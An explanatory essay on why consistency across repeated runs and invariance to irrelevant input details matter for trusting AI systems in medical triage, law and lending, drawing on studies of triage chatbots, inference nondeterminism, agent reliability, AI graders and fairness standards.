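# Consistent behaviour and insensitivity to irrelevant input details as grounds for trusting AI systems in sensitive domains

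## What justifies a user's trust in a deployed model

An AI system is consistent if it gives the same outcome when someone runs the same input again under the same conditions. It is invariant if the outcome stays the same when someone changes only details of the input that should not matter, such as a typo, a tone of voice, or a hospital's marker on the edge of a scan. Both properties matter most in fields such as medicine, law and lending, where the people who depend on the answers mostly cannot check them. Patients, for example, usually cannot tell good medical advice from bad, so their trust has to rest on something other than inspecting the answer.

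### What makes a domain sensitive

European law offers a workable test. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027, the European Commission must weigh a set of criteria before adding new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. These include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and how far people depend on the outcome, particularly because they cannot reasonably opt out. The Commission must also consider whether those people are in a weak position relative to whoever runs the system, for instance because they lack knowledge, and how easily anyone could reverse the outcome. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

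ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, meets most of these criteria. It gives health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to seek care (triage). *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system whose researchers tested the chatbot, reports that within weeks of the launch OpenAI put its use at about 40 million people a day. Lending meets the criterion of dependence more fully, because a loan applicant seldom gets to choose the bank's scoring software, while a patient can ignore a chatbot.

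### Vulnerability, contract and cause

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most useful account of what trust in such a system consists of. It starts from a simple sociological definition in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. A is vulnerable if A sees some outcome as bad for them, and as possible but not certain. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate than they deserve, because of the same score.

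A user can trust a model only when something is at stake. Someone who already knows the answer and asks the system out of curiosity is not trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

(Philosophers often keep "trust" for people and say "reliance" for objects, as when someone relies on a stool to hold their weight. The 2021 account uses "trust" because users tend to attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have any. Readers who prefer "reliance" for software can substitute it in most of what follows.)

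The next step is to say what the person trusts the system to do. "I trust this model" is incomplete in the way that "I trust my brother" is incomplete, since one might trust him with money and not with a car. For Jacovi and colleagues all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep a *contract*, meaning some specific behaviour the user counts on, and they insist that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. It could be correct answers, or privacy, or equal treatment of two groups. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which builds on their account, has a precise one: a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups. (The false positive rate is the share of people the system wrongly flags, among those it should not flag.)

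Even "correct answers" needs to be defined. Suppose a model that sorts cases into yes and no is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an analysis then shows that the model is right more often for some groups of loan applicants than for others, a loan officer has some idea which of its answers to use, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. On this view, "trust in model correctness" refers to knowing where the model works, so a contract always includes a context. A medical classifier can do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on patients with features that were rare there, and a contract that omits this difference would cover patients for whom the model does badly.

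A system is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the user, so people can trust a system that is not trustworthy or ignore one that is.

Jacovi and colleagues call a user's trust *warranted* if the system's ability to keep the contract, meaning to do what the user trusts it to do, causes that trust, so that a change in the ability would change the trust. Otherwise the trust is *unwarranted*. Suppose a user trusts a system to make correct predictions because its interface is polished. The interface is some evidence of the model's quality, since developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user would trust the system just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues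 point to a real case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, secretly make it worse, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The more people's trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted.

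It seems odd that trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted even when the model behind it happens to be excellent and never lets the user down. Other researchers would accept such trust. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found that they used competing terms for trust, such as appropriate, calibrated, warranted and justified. They call trust *appropriate* when the user's belief about how trustworthy the system is matches how trustworthy it is, wherever the belief came from. By this definition, a shopper who trusts a website for its looks may have appropriate trust by luck.

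The causal definition of justified trust is better for deployed software. Developers update these systems often, and the interface can look the same afterwards. Trust that only happens to match the system's current ability may no longer match it after the next update.

### Trust through reasoning and trust through behaviour

If a user's trust is warranted only when the system's ability causes it, a user who cannot judge the answers needs other evidence of that ability that they can observe. Jacovi and colleagues allow for two sources of such evidence.

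A user has *intrinsic* trust in a system when they understand how it really reaches its outputs and that process fits their prior idea of good reasoning on the task. A doctor earns this kind of trust by citing respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to follow the studies, only to see that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. A small decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions that anyone can read from top to bottom, can also earn intrinsic trust, but not from a layperson on an expert task, because they can follow every step without knowing whether the steps are sensible.

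It is difficult to base trust in a large AI system on its explanations, because a written explanation need not reflect how the system produced its output. In one asthma scenario from the Mount Sinai tests, ChatGPT Health mentioned early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A patient reading that explanation would have found the reasoning alarming and sound, and the advice inconsistent with it.

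*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour. A patient may trust a doctor this way because of a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for strict examinations. With AI systems, the evidence may come from experts who vouch for the system, data on real use, or test sets, which are collections of cases with known right answers. Users have rarely watched the system at work themselves, so they rely on other people's reports of how it behaved under conditions the users did not choose. This is why Jacovi and colleagues write that extrinsic trust is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". The model must be capable of keeping the contract, and the evaluation must be one that only a capable model could pass. Such an evaluation requires test cases that resemble the user's own, a world that does not change too much after the test, and a score that measures the contract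 rather than something close to it.

The dispute over ChatGPT Health's test results shows that a model's score can depend on the form in which it has to answer. The Mount Sinai team wrote 60 clinical scenarios, had three physicians set the correct urgency for each, and ran every scenario under 16 variations of context, for 960 interactions in all. Its main finding was that the system under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did. However, the model was instructed to choose A, B, C or D and ask no questions, as in an exam. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave an asthma emergency of their own to five other AI models and varied only the form of the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 0 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in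 all 25 when it answered in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct runs to 25. Two Claude models from Anthropic were right every time in either format.

The exam format did not always make models look more dangerous. In a second experiment, the same team ran six models on the original study's own scenarios. On the four scenarios that supplied the original emergency figure, under-triage was 17% with the exam format and 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. Every free-text error was a recommendation to be seen the same day, which the graders had to place on a scale whose top two levels were "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they grant that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice is scored. The original finding may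 therefore still hold for that product. But someone who trusted or distrusted a triage system because of any one of these percentages would be relying heavily on the answer format.

### Four messages to a triage assistant

ChatGPT Health and the models in that dispute are *language models*, systems trained to produce text. The text a language model receives is the *prompt*. Stanford lecture slides describe text generation as a loop. The model computes a probability, $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The random draw is called *sampling*, and a temperature setting controls how random it is.

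Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, and *The Evaluation of Generative AI Should Include Repetition to Assess Stability* warns that these answers sometimes flatly contradict each other. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the same simulated patients with chest pain in five separate sessions. A majority of the sessions agreed on the category of diagnosis for only 56% of the patients.

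Now imagine a triage assistant of this kind, and a person with angina, which is chest pain or tightness that occurs when the heart gets too little blood. The assistant receives four messages, each in a fresh conversation:

1. "I have angina. My chest goes tight on stairs and it passes in a few minutes. Do I need to be seen today?"
2. The same message, character for character.
3. "I have angnia. My chset goes tight on stairs and it pases in a few minuts. Do I need to be seen today?"
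4. "I have angina. My chest goes tight at rest and it passes in a few minutes. Do I need to be seen today?"

Messages 1 to 3 describe the same patient with the same complaint, so they should get the same answer. Tightness on exertion is the common pattern in angina. For people already diagnosed, the NHS's *Angina* page advises stopping, resting, taking the prescribed medicine, and calling an ambulance if the pain does not go away. Message 4 differs from message 1 by only two words, but the NHS tells patients whose angina comes on at rest to get urgent advice by phone. Pain without exertion can be a sign of unstable angina, which MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, describes as the most dangerous type and a warning that a heart attack could come soon. A rarer type of angina also occurs at rest and responds to medicine. Even so, an assistant that gave message 4 the same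 reassurance as message 1 would have missed the fact that should have changed its advice.

The assistant shows consistency if messages 1 and 2 get the same outcome, and invariance if messages 1 and 3 do. If the advice for message 4 is more urgent, the assistant shows *sensitivity to relevant changes*, which means that the outcome changes in the right direction when a relevant detail does. "Outcome" here means the level of urgency. The surrounding wording can vary freely, though measuring sameness in free text takes some care.

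Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior software practitioners in fields from banking to defence and found broad agreement that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. One practitioner, who works on defence surveillance, wanted predictable outcomes and said, "if I change the input slightly, you change the output slightly". That rule would be a mistake in triage, where the advice should depend on what a change means for the patient rather than how many words changed. Message 3 changes four words of message 1 and should get the same advice, while message 4 changes only two and may need quite different advice.

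Someone who cannot check a model's answers can still test for the first two properties. A patient could compare the replies to messages 1, 2 and 3 at home in two minutes, without medical training or a list of correct answers. If the replies differed in urgency, at least one of them would be wrong for the case. Matching replies would show less, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer. Testing message 4, however, requires the tester to know beforehand that pain at rest is more serious than pain on the stairs.

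## Consistency when the same case is run again

Suppose a patient with angina sends a message to an AI assistant, which suggests a routine appointment. A minute later the patient sends the same message again, and the assistant says to call an ambulance. The assistant is inconsistent, and the patient can't tell which answer to follow.

A system can be consistently wrong. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a language model marked and classified passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities, in three runs with identical settings. On average, the runs agreed on the category 88% of the time, and they agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did. But the model's annotations matched the human ones poorly. For the Hausa stories, the match scored 0.08 out of 1 under strict matching and 0.46 under the loosest of three matching rules.

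Consistency also differs from *determinism*, which means producing exactly the same text every time. A consistent system can word its advice differently as long as the advice is the same. *Logical coherence* means that answers to different questions don't contradict each other. An assistant that calls chest pain at rest an emergency, but elsewhere says that people with chest pain at rest can wait until Monday, is incoherent even if it answers each question the same way every time.

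The definition of consistency covers only runs "under the same conditions". A new version of the model is clearly a different condition. The answer can also change with how busy the company's servers are, but a patient can't see or control that, so an assistant whose answer changes for this reason is inconsistent from the patient's point of view.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

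The obvious source of variation is sampling, the random draw of each token. Developers can turn it off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. In theory, the model then produces the same text every time.

In practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". (Both are true, so up to this point the model was consistent without being deterministic.)

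The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. This rounding makes the order of addition matter. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step, but it gets 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first.

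Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference in order between two runs of the same prompt to batch size. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on how many there are. The number of other requests can therefore change the rounding in the patient's answer, though their content doesn't affect it. Another common explanation is that graphics chips (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel, and the order depends on which finishes first. The lab rejects this for language models, pointing out that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

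A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found more generally that the effects are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the answer from a different text, so long answers can end up very different.

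Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary between hardware set-ups by running four small models, with sampling off, on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied most for a *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when it used a common 16-bit number format. The variation disappeared on that test with a more precise 32-bit format.

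Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. Even with such fixes, outputs can differ between GPU designs, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve. Customers of a commercial model may have less control, since OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce slightly different outputs, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

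*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic output altogether. That goes too far for triage, but deterministic output can hide a model's uncertainty. If a model is almost evenly split between "see a doctor this week" and "go to the emergency department", a deterministic server will give the same answer every time, so asking again won't show the patient how close the choice was.

### Scoring consistency

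Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a formula for consistency of outcomes. A tester runs each of $T$ tasks several times and records each run as a success or a failure. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successes on task $t$, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t-1\right)^2$$

The square comes from the variance of a yes/no outcome, which is $p(1-p)$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. (An earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly.)

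The table below gives the score for a single task, next to two other ways of summarising repeated runs.

| Success rate on the task | Consistency score | Chance of at least one success in 5 runs | Chance of 5 successes in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little unless it is reported with accuracy. The score also counts only successes and failures, so a triage tool that gave five different wrong answers to the same patient would score 1 as well.

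With few runs, the score also overstates consistency on average. A tool that tosses a fair coin should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its average score is 0.2. At a true success rate of 0.8, the average over five runs is about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

The same system can look excellent in one of the last two columns and poor in the other. A programmer who can check each attempt automatically needs only one success, because they can discard the failures. A patient can't discard wrong answers this way. An airline whose chatbot handles the same refund question every day needs it to be right every time, and a system with a 90% success rate gets five out of five attempts right only 59% of the time.

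### Two tools that are right nine times in ten

Two hypothetical tools sort chest-pain messages into urgent and not urgent, and both are right 90% of the time. Tool A fails on the same tenth of cases on every run. Tool B has a 10% chance of failing on each case, independently on each run. Tool A's consistency score is 1 and Tool B's is 0.64.

If a clinic knows that A fails only on patients with pacemakers, it can send those patients to a nurse and use A for everyone else. Asking A about the same patient again wouldn't help, because A would make the same mistake. Comparing models of equal accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that developers can fix failures that stay on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, or put guardrails around them.

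There is no group of patients to keep away from B, but asking again works very well. If the clinic runs B five times and takes the majority answer, the chance that it is right is

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9^4)(0.1) + 10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) \approx 0.991$$

The clinic can reduce errors further by having a nurse take the cases where the votes split three to two, which are about 8% of the total. B's majority answer is then wrong on about 1 in 2,000 of the remaining cases.

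Real systems are a mixture, with success rates that differ from case to case. Voting helps only on cases that the tool gets right more than half the time. On a case that it gets right 40% of the time, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes a mixed tool more like A, because it nearly always gets most cases right but gets some wrong more often than before. The calculation also assumes that the runs fail independently.

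Which tool deserves more trust depends on what its users can do. A hospital that can test thousands of cases, and recognise the ones the tool gets wrong when they arrive, should prefer A, because one test run shows how A will treat that case in future, whereas B can pass a test today and fail the same case tomorrow. A service that can't find out in advance which cases fail, but can run the tool five times and take a vote before it acts, should prefer B. Voting doesn't help a system that acts on its first answer and can't undo the action.

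A patient who knows nothing about the tools and asks once has a 90% chance of getting the right answer from either. If the answer is wrong and the patient asks again, B may reveal the mistake by answering differently, while A will repeat it and seem more convincing as a result.

Lending is a harder case, because a tool like A would turn down the same creditworthy people at every bank that used it, while a tool like B would accept one applicant and refuse another with an identical file. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, and they warn of reputational damage and possible legal liability. In lending and law, where people in the same position have a claim to the same treatment, A is the better tool if someone audits it, because an auditor can find and reverse its errors. Without an audit, A is arguably worse, since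 its mistakes keep harming the same people.

Trust in either tool could be warranted, but under different contracts. The contract for A would be that it is right for everyone without a pacemaker, and for B that it is right about 99 times in 100 after a vote of five runs.

### The Princeton study of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured the consistency of *agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

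The tasks came from two *benchmarks* (standard test sets). GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve work such as browsing the web and handling files, at three levels of difficulty. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so variation in those models came from rounding and server effects instead of deliberate sampling. Reasoning models don't offer the setting and ran on their defaults.

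Outcome consistency was one of twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** also covers whether an agent takes similar actions, in a similar order and at a similar cost, on each run.
- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- **Safety** is how often an agent breaks rules such as checking a caller's identity, and how much harm results.

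The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The team kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, so agents able to solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

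Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a high score to a weak model that fails the same tasks every time. The team saw signs of this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), however, reports low consistency when small models answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, so it makes sense to test a small model before choosing it for its consistency.

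Consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks.

The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used two benchmarks and only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and the choice of what to average is partly a judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. The study is good evidence that agents' consistency did not improve as much as their accuracy in this period, but it is weaker evidence about a triage chatbot that answers one question, because an agent's task has many steps at which two runs can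 diverge.

### Legal questions and AI graders

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports the best-known repeat-run test on single questions. The researchers built 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which one judge dissented. Each question summarised the facts, gave the best argument for each side and asked which party should win. The researchers put each question to each of three models 20 times at temperature zero, and called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

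Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose temperature the researchers couldn't lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it. All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

The steadiest model in the study, Claude 3.5, agreed with the actual court only 53% of the time, so its consistency was no sign of accuracy. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. These were hard cases that had split real judges, so the changing answers may fairly reflect how close the cases were. But a lawyer who asks only once gets a confident analysis with no indication that another run might favour the other side. Deciding a case by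 chance can be grounds for removing a human judge, as when the Virginia Supreme Court removed one for settling a custody case with a coin toss.

Newer repeat-run studies mostly test graders, models that grade the output of other models (researchers call them "judges"). Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation, and an evaluation is weaker if its grader changes its verdict when the same case is run again.

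*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on classifying material such as possibly toxic text, repeating each request ten times. The rate of changed verdicts ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers chose mostly borderline items, so the rates on ordinary material are probably lower. Agreement among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would change when someone later argued back than one model's agreement with itself, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.42. A user who can make a few extra queries may therefore learn more by asking several models than by asking one model several times.

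Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older, cheaper OpenAI models to pick the better of two good answers and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each model was unanimous on about three questions in ten, and on another three in ten, more than a fifth of the runs differed from the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, so the five runs that were enough for Tool B would often be too few here. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

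Small amounts of noise can matter when scores are used to choose between closely ranked models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one grader score the same material ten times. The average scores were steady enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

A grader's consistency also depends on how researchers use it. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested graders on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. The most consistent, a Qwen 3 model, gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases, and its agreement with itself was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports 0.99 for a Qwen 3 model, using the same benchmark and statistic. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different instructions,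 but either way, a consistency figure describes a model in a particular set-up and may not hold for the same model in another.

In *Reliability without Validity*, a small Qwen model was the most repeatable grader on both benchmarks. Yet when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, its verdict changed on 19% of the items in one benchmark and 37% in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly less repeatable, but changed their verdicts on fewer than 4% of items after the swap.

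## Which details of an input count as irrelevant

When a model compares two answers, the order in which it reads them is clearly irrelevant, so a verdict that changes with the order is a failure of invariance. Most details of a medical message or a loan application are harder to classify. If an assistant's advice changes when a patient sounds more anxious, that is a fault only if anxiety should not affect the advice, which someone has to decide.

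Researchers who test models often decide for themselves which details are irrelevant. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) treats qualifications, evidence and case facts as relevant, and name, race, credential source and phrasing as irrelevant. Most of these choices seem reasonable, but credential source is debatable, since where a doctor trained can be good evidence of competence.

### Four standards

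An *irrelevant detail* is a feature of the input that, by some stated standard, should not affect the output. At least four standards are available, and a detail that is irrelevant by one can be relevant by another.

By the causal standard, a detail is irrelevant if it has no influence on the true answer. A hospital's marker on the edge of a scan has no effect on whether the patient is ill, so it is irrelevant to the diagnosis even if that hospital's patients tend to be sicker. This standard works well for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because they turn out to be right or wrong. It works poorly for prison sentences, because no fact independent of law and morality makes four years the correct sentence.

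By the professional standard, a detail is irrelevant if it would not change competent experts' decisions. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, apply this standard to medical triage to examine whether "models change their recommendations when physicians do not". Evaluators can use it without a theory of the disease, but any mistake the experts share becomes part of the standard.

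A detail is irrelevant by the legal standard if a rule forbids decision-makers to use it, and by the moral standard if it should not count even though it predicts the outcome. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that relying on a real causal link may still be unfair. Some laws rest on this idea. US lenders, for example, may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children and lose income as a result, even if the statistics are accurate.

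Age in lending shows how far the standards can diverge. A careful loan officer would want to consider a borrower's age because it can affect repayment, for instance when income falls at retirement. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age as a predictor, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for their age as the best-treated younger group. A loan officer who judges applications individually may not count age directly, but may consider whether an applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid. A 25-year-old might still object on moral grounds to a worse score based on how other 25-year-olds behave.

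A tester who changes an applicant's age from 45 to 70 can therefore count only a drop in the score as a fault, because the law lets a scoring system add points for the older applicant's age but not deduct them. If the tester changes the age from 45 to 25 instead, the law allows the score to move either way.

### Hard cases

A patient's sex should make no difference to the treatment of a sprained ankle. It can matter for heart symptoms, because women having a heart attack are more likely than men to have symptoms such as nausea or breathlessness. Researchers who swap a patient's sex in test cases try to allow for such differences. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) first removed cases of gendered conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, along with any mention of pregnancy, menstruation or gender-relevant organs. Gourabathina and colleagues filtered their cases with a list of gender-specific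 terms. Such filters remove prostate cancer but would normally leave in a case of chest pain, because its wording is not gendered. If a model then gives the woman more urgent advice than the man, the test may count a medically justified difference as an error.

Models can be unreliable judges of whether a patient's gender matters. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), researchers gave models a male, female or unspecified persona and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to each case, and whether it was necessary. In cardiology, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, judged it relevant in 30.8% of cases with a male persona and 23.1% with a female one. (These figures would fit 4 and 3 cases out of 13, so the difference may be a single case.) GPT-4.1's answers on relevance varied less with the persona. But with an unspecified persona, both models judged gender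 necessary in more infectious-disease cases than they judged it relevant, which is incoherent because a necessary detail must also be relevant.

An anxious tone may be only a manner of speaking, or it may be a symptom, since a sudden feeling of dread can accompany a heart attack. A rewrite that makes a patient sound unsure can also change the doctor's evidence, because "I think the pain started on Tuesday" is weaker evidence than "the pain started on Tuesday".

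Gourabathina and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. They acknowledge that an unchanged yes/no decision doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. One of their questions was whether the patient needed to be seen in person, and a clinic, urgent care and an emergency department all counted as "yes". A physician who would send the calm patient to a clinic and the anxious one to an emergency department would have answered "yes" for both.

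A hardship story in a loan application can mix evidence with appeals for sympathy. Suppose an applicant writes that they missed four payments while in hospital, have been back at work for a year, and have two children who need a home. Under the CFPB's rule, a lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, information suggesting that the history misrepresents their creditworthiness. The hospital stay and the return to work are such information. The children's need for a home is not evidence that the applicant can repay, and the lender may not assume that raising them will interrupt the applicant's income. A test that deletes the whole story and expects the same decision would penalise a system for following the rule, so a better test would change one fact at a time.

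Dialect has no effect of its own on whether someone repays a loan, but it can reveal ethnicity, and US lenders may not consider race or national origin. A language model could give speakers of a dialect lower scores without anyone intending it. Until July 2026, the lending rules included an *effects test*, under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed that test, and its rule now covers neutral-looking criteria only if they are proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people. On the regulator's current reading, an unintended dialect penalty may be lawful, but it is still a fault by the causal standard and, for most people, by the moral one.

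A system cannot always ignore dialect. "I was sick last night" usually means vomiting in Britain, while in the United States it can mean any illness. A triage assistant has to use dialect to work out what a patient means, and then give the same advice to patients who mean the same thing.

A defendant's likeable character matters at some stages of a case and not at others. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal in which the defendant either regretted the violence of the war or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's attitude had no bearing on the legal question, and GPT-4o disregarded it, but it had influenced professional judges in an earlier experiment with the same case. If the professional standard means what experts actually do, it conflicts here with the legal standard. Posner and Saran leave open whether the model or the judges did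 better. The conflict may be limited to unusual cases. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up, responded to the criticism that a war-crimes trial is far from a judge's normal work, and found that neither the judges nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party.

Remorse can count at sentencing. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a federal judge first calculates a recommended range, with an adjustment for defendants who accept responsibility. The calculation excludes race, sex and socioeconomic status, and it generally leaves out education, employment record and family ties. The judge must then consider the defendant's history and characteristics when choosing the actual sentence. An AI tool that calculates the range should therefore generally ignore family ties, but a tool that advises on the final sentence may need to consider them.

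### When demands for invariance conflict

A list of irrelevant details that serves one purpose may not serve another. Binkyte and colleagues argue that four common aims for AI systems are each a demand for stable behaviour under a different kind of change:

- **Fairness** requires stability when a protected attribute, such as sex or age group, changes.
- **Robustness** requires stability when the setting changes, for instance when a model moves to a new hospital.
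- **Privacy** requires stability when developers add or remove one person's record in the training data.
- **Explainability** requires stability under irrelevant changes and an understandable response to relevant ones.

All four aims can conflict with accuracy, because a model scores best on data like its training data when it uses every predictive pattern, including those the aims rule out. The aims can also conflict with one another. Developers can protect privacy by adding random noise to the data, but the noise obscures the patterns for small groups first, which makes the model less fair. It also obscures the relationships that an explanation would need to describe.

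Binkyte and colleagues propose *selective invariance* as a remedy. The developer draws a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and decides for each pathway of arrows whether the system may use it. In their worked example, the system predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Pathway | What it represents | Decision |
|---|---|---|
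| Age group → lab results → readmission | A clinical effect of age | Keep |
| Age group → insurance type → readmission | Insurance standing in for age | Block |
| Age group → readmission | A direct effect of age | Block |
| Hospital → readmission | Real differences in hospital policy | Keep |
| Hospital → artifact in the data | A trace of the equipment or record-keeping, with no effect on readmission | Ignore |

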